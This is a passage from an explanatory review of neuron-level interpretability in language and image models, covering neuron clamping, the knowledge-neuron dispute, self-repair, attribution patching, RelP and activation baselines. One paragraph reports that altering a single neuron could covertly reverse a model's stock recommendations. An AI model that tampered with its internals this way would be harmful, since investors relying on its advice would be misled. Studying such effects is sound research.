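A neuron for "California" in the last layer had the opposite effect. When Davies clamped it at strongly negative values, the probability of "California" after "I live in" approached 100%. A gated neuron can easily behave this way, though Davies calls the result curious. Its plain weights may match the vector for "California" while its output weights point in the opposite direction. Davies also describes the clamped units as neurons of the up projection, so the clamp may have been on the plain sum. In that case, the gate value still multiplied the clamped sum, and a negative gate value would reverse the effect.

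Davies then clamped the "dog" neuron at 145 in the version of Llama trained as an assistant and asked the model for its favorite animal. Without the clamp, five sample answers mentioned elephants, a cat, dogs and a sloth, among others. With it, all five were about dogs, though one praised a nonexistent breed called "houndshounds". The method worked less well for rarer subjects. A search for a "Dumbledore" neuron found one for wizards in general, and clamping it made the model talk about wizards but not about Dumbledore.

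These experiments show that one neuron can be enough to change an answer, but not how much the "dog" neuron contributed at its normal value. The strongly negative clamp doesn't show this either, because it pushes against "dog" instead of just removing the neuron's support. In the last layer, a large enough clamp makes the final vector point almost directly along or against the neuron's output weights. The prediction is then nearly the same for any text, and one could work it out from the parameters.

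In *It's not you, it's your AI*, a newsletter for investors, Klement describes experiments by Park and colleagues (2026) on five open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Changing the activation of a single neuron in each model could reverse the model's recommendation about a stock or a portfolio. This supports the conclusion that someone with access to a model's internals could create an investment bias without changing the prompt, but not Klement's broader conclusion that every language model has one. To find what causes a model's ordinary recommendations, researchers would need a different test that keeps the neuron's activation within its normal range.

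### The dispute over knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues investigated whether individual facts have their own neurons. They used a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each and gave it sentences with a blank at the end, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each sentence, they used gradients to score the neurons, then kept those that scored highly across most wordings of the same fact. This left an average of about four neurons per fact across 27,738 facts.

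Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 60% would fall to about 43%.

For comparison, Dai and colleagues repeated the selection, this time scoring each neuron by its activation. This directly tested the common assumption that more active neurons matter more to the prediction, and the results gave it little support. The method again chose about four neurons per fact, but setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3% instead of raising it.

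The recordings help explain this failure. Neurons chosen for their high activations were high on nearly every text, averaging 2.47 on texts that contained both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 2.24 on random texts. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost half of these neurons on average. Neurons chosen by gradient averaged 0.49 on the matching texts and about zero on random ones, and facts about different relations shared almost none of them. Some of the averages for individual texts are as low as −0.59, which is lower than GELU can return, so the recorded values may be pre-activations.

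In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) agreed that one can find such neurons but disputed that they hold knowledge. They applied the same search to grammar, using pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron associated with "these" and "those" and another associated with "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made a range of plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely.

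Changing the neuron's value also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it appears more often before plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, a pattern that overlaps with the grammatical rule but isn't the same.

Niu and colleagues' more serious objection is that the effect is small. BERT preferred the correct word in every sentence of one grammar test, and it still did so in 94.8% of them after they set the relevant neuron to zero. In three related tests, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. They also cite an evaluation in which changing knowledge neurons replaced one factual answer with another in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of facts.

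Both sets of results can be right, because a large change in probability doesn't always change the model's answer. If the correct answer starts at 60% and the runner-up at 15%, lowering the correct answer to 43% still leaves it the most likely. The small number of changed answers is better evidence against the idea that four neurons store a fact than the discovery of grammar neurons, since a method for finding influential neurons should find both grammar neurons and knowledge neurons.

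Niu and colleagues found a similar problem with ROME, which rewrites MLP weights instead of changing activations. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", but it still answered "dentist" when they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain". The edit had changed the model's response to particular words but had not removed the original fact.

### Swaps between nearly identical texts

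Some single neurons have much larger effects. Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models whether short statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail, and kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly. They searched the parameters for neurons and other units that make words such as "true" or "false" more or less likely, then swapped the units' values between the paired statements.

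In Llama 3 8B, swapping one neuron cut the correct verdict's lead, summed over the true and the false statement, from 7.78 to 3.67, a drop of 53%. The correct verdicts still led on average, so they did not depend on this neuron alone. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, swapping two neurons removed between 54% and 57% of the lead. The effect may be concentrated in so few neurons partly because every statement in this task leads to one of the same two answers.

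In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used swaps to study a common failure. When asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", many models still answer "Madrid". Across eight models, this kind of error occurred in 37% to 71% of the cases where the model had correctly answered the question without "not".

Their main experiments used Gemma 3 12B. They first took negated questions on which the model did change its answer, for example to "Paris", and compared each neuron's activation at the last position with and without "not" in the question. A gradient-based score selected 3,533 neurons, or 1% of those in the layers they examined. They then ran the model on new negated questions but set these neurons to their values from the same questions without "not". This changed the model's preferences among answers more than swapping the values of randomly chosen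 neurons did. It also weakened the preference for the new answer over other answers of the same type.

The neurons favored much the same city whichever capital the question was about, so they seemed to promote a default alternative. The mechanism was therefore most likely to fail when the question excluded that city.

Yoon and colleagues also studied the failures, in which the model repeated its original answer despite the "not". The selected activations had still changed between the original question and the negated one, but less than in the successes. Doubling those changes reduced the share of repeated answers from 100% to 58.6%. For instance, a neuron with an activation of 1.0 on the original question and 1.4 on the negated one would be set to 1.8. Any different answer counted as a change, so the result does not show how many of the new answers were suitable.

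Ranking neurons by activation would be a poor way to find these changes, because a neuron that goes from 4.0 to 4.1 when "not" appears would rank above one that goes from 0 to 1, even though the second changed ten times as much.

### Self-repair

A neuron may contribute substantially to a prediction even if removing it barely changes that prediction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a reason to suspect this. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, as it completed factual sentences. They measured the direct contribution of each layer's attention and MLP to the top word's logit, and how much that logit changed when they replaced the attention or MLP output with the one from a different sentence.

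Ablation also removes information that later layers might have used, so McGrath and colleagues expected its effect to be at least as large as the loss of the direct contribution alone. For most sentences and layers, the effect was smaller. In one example, when they ablated attention in layer 18, the direct contribution of attention in layer 20 grew and made up for part of the loss. Several late MLPs that had been lowering the top word's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

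Later work usually calls this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated part's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found this effect in many late heads across several families of models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

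Part of the repair comes from normalization. Suppose the correct word's logit is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but it usually also shortens the final vector. If the model now divides by a number about 2% smaller, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the measured loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5, even with no change in later heads or neurons. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. Setting a head's output to zero, called zero ablation, can exaggerate the effect. For one head in Pythia 160M, it could raise the correct word's logit even when the head had been supporting that word.

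Later neurons do some of the remaining repair. For example, a head might add 2 to a word's logit and cause a later neuron to subtract 1.4. If researchers ablate the head, the neuron may stop subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair. When they ablated one late head in Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron in the final layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The most helpful neurons varied with the text.

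Ahmad and colleagues argue that "repair" does not require the model to detect damage and respond to it, though the word suggests that it does. In the example above, the later neuron subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds, both before and after the ablation. After the ablation the head adds nothing, so the neuron subtracts nothing. They call such a unit a counterweight.

To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues returned to the true-or-false task and moved the main neurons in steps between their values on the two statements. A backup that switches on after damage should contribute little until the signal is weak and then rise, while a counterweight should respond in proportion at every step. Of 81 later neurons and other units, 68 changed their contribution reliably as the main neurons' values changed, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results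 at three steps and used them to predict the results at two steps in between. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

This account is convincing for the units Ahmad and colleagues tested, which they selected because the units' weights favored or opposed words related to truth. They don't rule out true backups elsewhere, and Rushing and Nanda, who studied ordinary text, thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than it seems to explain for attention heads on ordinary text.

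A neuron can contribute a lot to a prediction even if ablating it has little effect. An effect of 0.1 might come from a neuron that contributes 0.1, or from one that contributes 2 while later parts of the model offset 1.9 of that contribution. Comparing the effect with the neuron's direct contribution can reveal the second case. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding normalization fixed during the ablation and replacing the neuron's value with something other than zero. They are less sure whether to call a part important or irrelevant if its large contribution is always fully offset, since either description could be reasonable.

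Ablation is still useful for finding the most influential parts of a model because their effects are much larger than most others. If one part contributes 5 to a logit and most others contribute less than 0.1, 60% self-repair still leaves an effect of 2, which is easy to find. Mistakes are more likely among parts with moderate effects, where differences in self-repair can change which ones seem to matter.

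## Ranking neurons by activation times gradient

Ablating every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time, takes 458,752 runs of the model for one position in one text, or about 76 minutes at a hundred runs per second. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing the inside of language models, describes a quicker way to start, which is to estimate all the effects from gradients and then run real interventions on the neurons that look important.

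A neuron's gradient is how much a chosen output changes per unit of change in the neuron's activation, for very small changes. The output might be the difference between the model's scores for "does" and "do". A backward pass computes the gradient by working from the output back through the layers. One ordinary run of the model and one backward pass give the gradient for every neuron at every position.

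### From a slope to a score

Let M(a) be the output when a neuron has activation a and the text stays the same, and let M′(a) be the slope at that activation. If the output responds roughly in a straight line, replacing a with another value b changes it by

M(b) − M(a) ≈ (b − a) × M′(a)

Reversing the sign gives the amount that the actual activation adds to the output, compared with the baseline b:

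attribution score = (a − b) × M′(a)

The baseline can be the neuron's activation on a contrasting text. The score then estimates the effect of swapping in that activation, and researchers call the method attribution patching. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the two factors with "key" and "keys". A neuron that activates strongly for plural subjects and weakly for singular ones has a large activation difference, but it gets a high score only if the model's output also depends on it.

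With a baseline of zero, the score becomes a × M′(a), or activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the score this way and uses it because masking millions of neurons one by one would take too much computation.

For a neuron in the last layer, activation times gradient equals the neuron's direct contribution if normalization is held fixed. For earlier neurons, the gradient also includes all their effects through later layers.

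Suppose three neurons have the values below, and the output is the lead of "does" over "do".

| Neuron | Activation | Slope | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8.0 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| R | −1.5 | −2.0 | 3.0 |

Sorting by activation size puts P first and Q last. By attribution score, Q contributes six times as much as P, although its activation is one-twentieth the size. P's gradient might be small because its output weights favor both verbs equally, or because it has little effect on later layers. R's activation and gradient are both negative, so their product is positive, and R supports "does" more than either of the others.

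### Activation alone compared with attribution

Dai and colleagues' work on knowledge neurons was already one reason to doubt rankings by activation. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) compared ranking methods more broadly, on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months. They used each of eight methods to pick ten MLP neurons per question, then set those neurons' parameters to zero and measured the probability of the correct answer. The table shows five of the methods.

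| How the ten neurons were picked | GPT-2 Large | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Activation × length of output weights | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Rank of the answer among the words the neuron favors | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Activation × that rank's reciprocal | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Increase in the answer's log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |

Removing the ten neurons with the largest activations made the correct answer slightly more likely on average. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons support competing words. Activation size helped when they combined it with information about the answer, as the fifth row shows.

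Yu and Ananiadou's best method, which doesn't use a gradient, adds a neuron's output to the residual stream at that neuron's layer, applies the unembedding there, and records how much the answer's log probability rises. This finds neurons in late layers that promote the answer directly, but misses earlier neurons that work by activating those later neurons. They looked for the earlier neurons separately, by taking the dot product of an earlier neuron's output with a later neuron's input weights.

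In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues tested gradients themselves in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that work together on many texts. For each text, they scored the neurons at the last position and kept the top five in each layer. They then grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They counted a text as explained if, within a set of layers, setting some group to zero changed the prediction a lot and setting nearly all neurons outside that group to zero changed it very little.

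They repeated the search with different scores and tested the resulting groups on the same 852,263 texts.

| Score used to pick neurons | Texts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Ranking by activation alone did no better than the shuffled groups. Shilov and colleagues made these by swapping neurons between the groups that activation times gradient had found, so they still contained neurons that matter to some prediction and are a fairly demanding baseline. Ranking by gradient alone did much better than activation alone but worse than the product of the two, which makes sense because a neuron with a large gradient contributes little if its activation is near zero.

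The percentages measure the whole search procedure. Even with the best score, about 90% of the texts remained unexplained. A narrower check tested whether the score picks out neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons out of 14,336 included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* argues for scoring neurons by their activation times the length of their output weights. This score needs no chosen response and avoids gradients, which can be noisy, so researchers can compare neurons across languages and kinds of input. It is useful for finding neurons that write a lot to the residual stream on harmful requests. But it doesn't help explain a particular next word, because it doesn't depend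 on that word and is the same whether the question is why the model chose "Paris" or why it didn't choose "London".

### Where a straight line fails

The score extends the slope at the current activation in a straight line to the baseline, so it is wrong whenever the real response is not linear. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and adds 2 to the lead of "does" over "do" per unit of activation. If the total lead is 8 and these are the only candidates, "does" has a probability of 99.97%. Removing the neuron would cut the lead to 2 and the probability to 88%, a loss of about 12 percentage points. Activation times gradient gives an estimated loss of only 0.2 points, because small changes in the lead barely affect the probability when it is 99.97%.

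This problem, called saturation, goes away here if the output is the lead instead of the probability, because the lead responds linearly. Saturation can also occur inside the model. A head that gives almost all of its attention to one token hardly reacts to a small change in its inputs, although a full swap might move its attention to another token. *AtP* (2024) reports that this made attribution patching miss many important parts of attention. The fix is to recompute the attention weights with the swapped values and use the gradient only for the later steps.

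An estimate can also be too large when the response is nonlinear. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates with the measured effects of swapping connections between parts of a model. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance and were typically about twice the measured effect.

It is natural to suspect the neuron's own activation function, but Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from later layers. They expanded the error as

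error = ½ × (size of the change)² × curvature + smaller terms

where curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. The curvature of the whole later network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature alone made it much worse.

Zhang and Wang instead computed the network's curvature with an extra backward pass. This usually reduced the error, by 56% to 67% for pre-activations but only 2% to 7% for activations. They attribute the smaller reduction to the fact that the output already responds almost linearly to a neuron after its activation function is applied. Attention heads were harder to estimate. In GPT-2, the head with the seventh-largest real effect ranked 27th in the estimates.

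The accuracy of the estimates for MLP neurons depends on the task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, swapped neurons in Gemma 2 9B and compared the results with the estimates. For subject-verb agreement, replacing the 32 largest estimates in a layer with exact measurements was enough to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect. For factual completions, 5,664 estimates had to be replaced. The remaining errors on a text often had the same sign, so Zhang and colleagues measured a small sample exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered the error by 17% to 26% in the same computing time.

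Normalization causes a subtler failure. Scaling up the whole final vector by 1% barely changes the logits, because normalization divides the increase back out. Multiplying every term in the final vector by its slope and adding the results therefore gives about zero, even if the word's logit is 15. The scores cannot be read as shares of the logit, and large positive scores must be balanced by negative ones.

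### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients deal with bends by measuring the slope at several points between the baseline and the actual activation:

score = (a − b) × average slope between b and a

If only one neuron's activation changes and the points are close enough together, this equals the exact effect, because the small changes add up to the whole change. In the saturation example, ten evenly spaced points give a loss of about 9 percentage points, much closer to the true 12 than the single-slope estimate of 0.2. The result is still too low because the slope changes quickly near the baseline.

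The method was first designed for a model's inputs, and researchers have since adapted it to neurons. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) traces this history through to knowledge neurons and notes that some later work returned to the single product of activation and gradient because it needs only one backward pass. Computing a separate path for every component is slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for each attention head would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task with an 8-billion-parameter model. Faster versions move many components together, but the score no longer isolates the effect of any one component.

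RelP (relevance patching) instead changes the backward pass. The model runs normally on the text, but the backward pass holds constant the number that normalization divides by, the attention weights, and the multiplier inside SiLU or GELU. The remaining computation is nearly linear. For example, when the normalization divisor is fixed, the contributions to the final vector add up to the logit instead of zero.

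Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two sums. Suppose the sums are 3 and 2, so their product is 6. The slope is 2 for the first sum and 3 for the second, so value times slope gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves the slopes, which brings the total back to 6. Without this half rule, scores would double each time a path passed through a gated MLP.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested the method on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the model should predict "Anna". For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects of real swaps was 0.006 for ordinary gradient estimates and 0.956 for RelP's. But in a benchmark on Llama 3.1 that scored connections between heads and MLPs, RelP tied with the best version of ordinary attribution patching, each with an average error of 0.08.

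Freezing the normalization constant also makes RelP leave out the main effect of entropy neurons in the last layer. These neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues described, act mostly by changing that constant.

### About 200 neurons for choosing a verb

Arora and colleagues used these scores to find out how many neurons a model needs for subject-verb agreement. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence opening.

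| Opening | Verb | Changed noun | New verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | athletes | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | secretary | has |

For each kind, they used 300 pairs of openings to compute scores and 40 other pairs for testing. The output was the difference between the two verbs' logits. They averaged each neuron's score at each position over the 300 pairs and kept the neurons with the highest averages.

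To test a set, they replaced the activations of all neurons outside it with their averages and let the rest of the model run as usual. The result depends on the lead of the correct verb in four conditions: the intact model, every neuron at its average, only the chosen set active, and only the other neurons active. Two measures summarize it:

faithfulness = (lead with chosen set − lead with averages) / (intact lead − lead with averages)

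completeness = (lead with the others − lead with averages) / (intact lead − lead with averages)

If the intact lead is 5 and averaging every neuron reduces it to 1, a set that gives a lead of 4.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the remaining neurons give a lead of 1.2 on their own, the set's completeness is 0.05. The ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If a sufficient set has substitutes elsewhere in the model, its completeness will be higher.

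With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures, averaged over the four tasks. A six-token opening has about 2.75 million neuron activations in this model. So few neurons are needed partly because the others are held at their averages, which preserve whatever is the same in all the sentences. The 200 neurons account for the choice between singular and plural, but the others may still help the model predict a verb at all. Attention also keeps working normally, so the result doesn't mean that 200 neurons could do the task without the rest of the network.

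Sets of MLP output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than sets of neurons to perform as well, even though the output vector has fewer coordinates than the MLP has neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the activation function, which acts on individual neurons but not on individual output coordinates.

They made the same comparison with the features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had expected to give much smaller circuits than neurons. With ten-step integrated gradients, circuits needed somewhat more neurons than features. RelP closed this gap with a single backward pass. Results were similar for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Neurons are also more practical, since a sparse autoencoder requires separate training and never reproduces the original vectors perfectly.

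This doesn't settle the debate about superposition, because the test only counts how many neurons a task needs. A neuron that is important for choosing "does" can still respond to unrelated things in other texts.

The neurons seem relevant to grammar. In openings like "The secretaries near the cars", neurons in the middle layers were important at "secretaries", and one of them activates strongly on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, most of the top neurons were in the last few layers. One in layer 30 has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative activations on some singular Russian nouns and pronouns. Its automatic description doesn't mention singular number, and Arora and colleagues noticed the pattern only when they read its top texts.

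Paired sentences are hard to construct for most questions about a model, so Arora and colleagues also computed scores from single sentences, with zero as the baseline. The sets of neurons needed were still much smaller than the sets of MLP outputs, and RelP did better than integrated gradients again. Both findings also held when they replaced the activations of neurons outside the set with zero instead of their averages.

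### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied questions that take more than one step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained as an assistant and 50 questions of this form. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, 257 had scores of at least 0.5% of the output for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

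To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top prediction, and the changes fitted the groups' labels. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of another state. This suggests that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step before answering.

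Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, also had a large effect on its own. Its activation is negative on these questions. Scaling it to between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions. These activations are much closer to normal than those clamped at values in the hundreds, so this result is better evidence that the neuron matters to the ordinary answer.

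The other 234 high-scoring neurons are harder to explain. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Single scores and group effects

An attribution score describes one neuron's effect while all the others keep their usual values, so scores can mislead when neurons' effects overlap. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The model normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but setting all six neurons to zero changes its prediction to "crucial".

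They examined the group more closely while holding nearly all the other neurons in those layers at zero. Removing any one of the six then made almost no difference, but removing all six had a large effect. One neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the group's effect alone, and the other five could replace it. Ablating them one at a time under these conditions would therefore have missed all six. Activation times gradient found the group, perhaps because the search kept five neurons in every layer however small their scores were.

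Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found an even larger mismatch in a small model that solves math problems step by step. The median effect of removing one neuron was smaller than rounding error, and neuron rankings from two halves of the data were almost unrelated. Rankings became repeatable only for groups of about 100 neurons. For each of 50 such groups, the sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted that removing the group would help the model, but removing it hurt the model in 90% of cases.

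Mishra measured effects over whole stretches of reasoning, while Arora and colleagues studied a single choice between two verbs. Such a narrow choice is much more likely to depend on a few neurons whose effects are large enough to measure.

### Different outputs and baselines

Even an exact score measures only a neuron's effect on the chosen output, relative to the chosen baseline. For the verbs, the output was the difference between two logits, so a neuron that raised both equally would score zero. For the capitals, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits, so a neuron that raised all five equally would get a high score even though it wouldn't change which of the five was highest.

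Shilov and colleagues compared scores based on three outputs. Scores based on the log probability of the model's top prediction explained 9.94% of texts, those based on the log probability of the actual next word explained 8.88%, and those based on the top prediction's lead over the runner-up explained 8.74%. These differences are small compared with the gap between scores with and without gradients.

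In other cases the choice of output matters a great deal. A model reasoning through a math problem usually states the answer before giving it formally, so the final answer is nearly certain whichever component one removes. Mishra scored attention heads by how much ablating them affected either the final answer or the reasoning, then removed the 40 lowest-scoring heads out of 336. Accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower with the answer-based scores than with the reasoning-based ones. The difference was similar in another model of the same size but unclear in two larger ones.

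The choice of baseline can completely reverse a ranking. The table gives three neurons' activations for "The athlete that the managers like", their activations for the same phrase with "athletes", and the average of the two. The slope is how much the lead of "does" changes per unit of activation.

| Neuron | Singular | Plural | Average | Slope | Score from zero | Score from average | Score from plural |
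|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| F | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| G | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Neuron E has the same values as in the earlier ablation example. With a baseline of zero, it appears to be the main reason for "does", even though little of its contribution depends on the noun. This may be why searches with a zero baseline tend to find neurons that matter on almost every text. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that ranked in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of texts, and left them out of their groups.

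*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) raises another objection to the zero baseline, that a neuron at zero can still carry information. Neuron G is an example, as was neuron C in the earlier swap with "apple" and "stone". Activation times gradient always gives G a score of zero, however steep its slope, but G is the most important of the three neurons when the plural sentence is the baseline.

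## What is lost when small activations are removed

Activation times gradient gives a neuron a score near zero when its activation is near zero, and describing a neuron by its top texts ignores its small activations. These shortcuts are reasonable if small activations matter little, but experimental results on this seem to conflict. When researchers removed single neurons from an image classifier, most of each neuron's effect was on images where its activation was unremarkable. Yet when engineers set the smallest half of the values inside a language model to zero, the model worked nearly as well as before.

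### One neuron across 50,000 images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Its neurons are channels, which apply the same weights at every location in an image and so produce a grid of values instead of one number. Oikarinen and Weng used the average of the grid as the neuron's activation. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured its impact on each of 50,000 images:

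impact = ½ × (change in accuracy / total accuracy − change in loss / total loss)

Each change is the value with the neuron minus the value without it. The loss measures prediction error, so a positive impact means that the neuron helped. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated how much of its total effect fell on the highest-ranked ones:

top impact = sum of |impact| over the top images / sum of |impact| over all images

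If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the effect.

| Images, ranked by activation | Neurons in the first layer | Neurons in the last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image among the 100 that activate a neuron most has about eight times the effect of an average image. But those 100 images together account for only 1.5% of the total effect, and one popular method describes a neuron from only its top 15. The half of the images with the lowest activations accounts for more than a fifth of the effect, and for nearly half in the first layer.

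These percentages depend on the absolute values in the formula, so they show where a neuron changes the result, which may not be where it helps. Suppose a neuron improves the result by 10 units on each of 10 images and changes it by 0.2 units on each of 990 others, improving half of those and worsening the other half. The absolute effects add up to 298 units, and the top 10 images account for only a third of that. But the small effects cancel, so the neuron's whole net benefit comes from those 10 images.

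A changed answer also counts for much more than a changed probability. If the network classifies 40,000 images correctly and its loss averages 1 per image, turning one right answer into a wrong one has about 12 times the impact of raising the loss on one image by 0.1. Answers change most easily when two categories are nearly tied, because even a small activation can then change which one the network picks. Some of the effect at low activations may come from these near ties.

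### Different concepts at different activations

In ResNet-50, a neuron's small activations often respond to different things than its large ones, which makes them harder to ignore. For example, one neuron in the last group of layers activates most strongly on images of snow and skiing, and more weakly on images of dogs and similar animals.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …, fitted to its activations on all images. These descriptions predicted the activations of ResNet-50 neurons on new images with a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. They did much worse at reproducing the neurons' effects. On a scale where always guessing the neuron's average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the descriptions scored 0.07 and the earlier methods scored about 0.02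 or less.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and looked for a separate description of each. They studied image networks trained to recognize scenes, using pictures whose regions were labeled by object and color. For each range, an algorithm searched for the combination of up to three labels that best matched the regions where the neuron's activation fell in that range. One neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another matched streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose.

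In a network with ReLU neurons, 93% of the lowest ranges received labels such as "black or blue or grey". The algorithm gave such labels to every range in untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues concluded that the lowest range usually has no specific meaning. In a network whose neurons could also have negative activations, the middle range, around zero, was unspecific 95% of the time. The most negative and most positive ranges were unspecific only 5% of the time, so distance from zero seemed to matter more than sign.

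Even the lowest range of activations had some influence on predictions. La Rosa and colleagues masked one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking the highest changed 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so a single very high activation probably has far more influence than a single low one.

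They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% of them respond to unrelated things somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% when they considered only the highest activations. Both counts are subjective, but the difference is large enough to suggest that looking only at the highest activations makes neurons seem more selective than they are.

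The closest comparable work on language models is *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025). Its "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, which correspond to the residual stream and not to MLP neurons. The researchers recorded these coordinates on news articles about world affairs, sports, business and technology. For a given topic, a coordinate's values usually formed a bell curve, often with a different center from the curves for other topics. A moderate value could therefore be as typical of business news as a high value was of sports.

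Haider and colleagues made a model fail on one topic but not on others. They picked the coordinates with the highest activations for that topic and set them to zero, either always or only when a coordinate's value was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the topic.

| Llama 3.2 3B, news articles | Always zero | Zero only within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on the chosen topic | 93 points | 94 points |
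| Accuracy lost on the other topics | 66 points | 48 points |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (7.0 before) | 12.8 | 8.0 |

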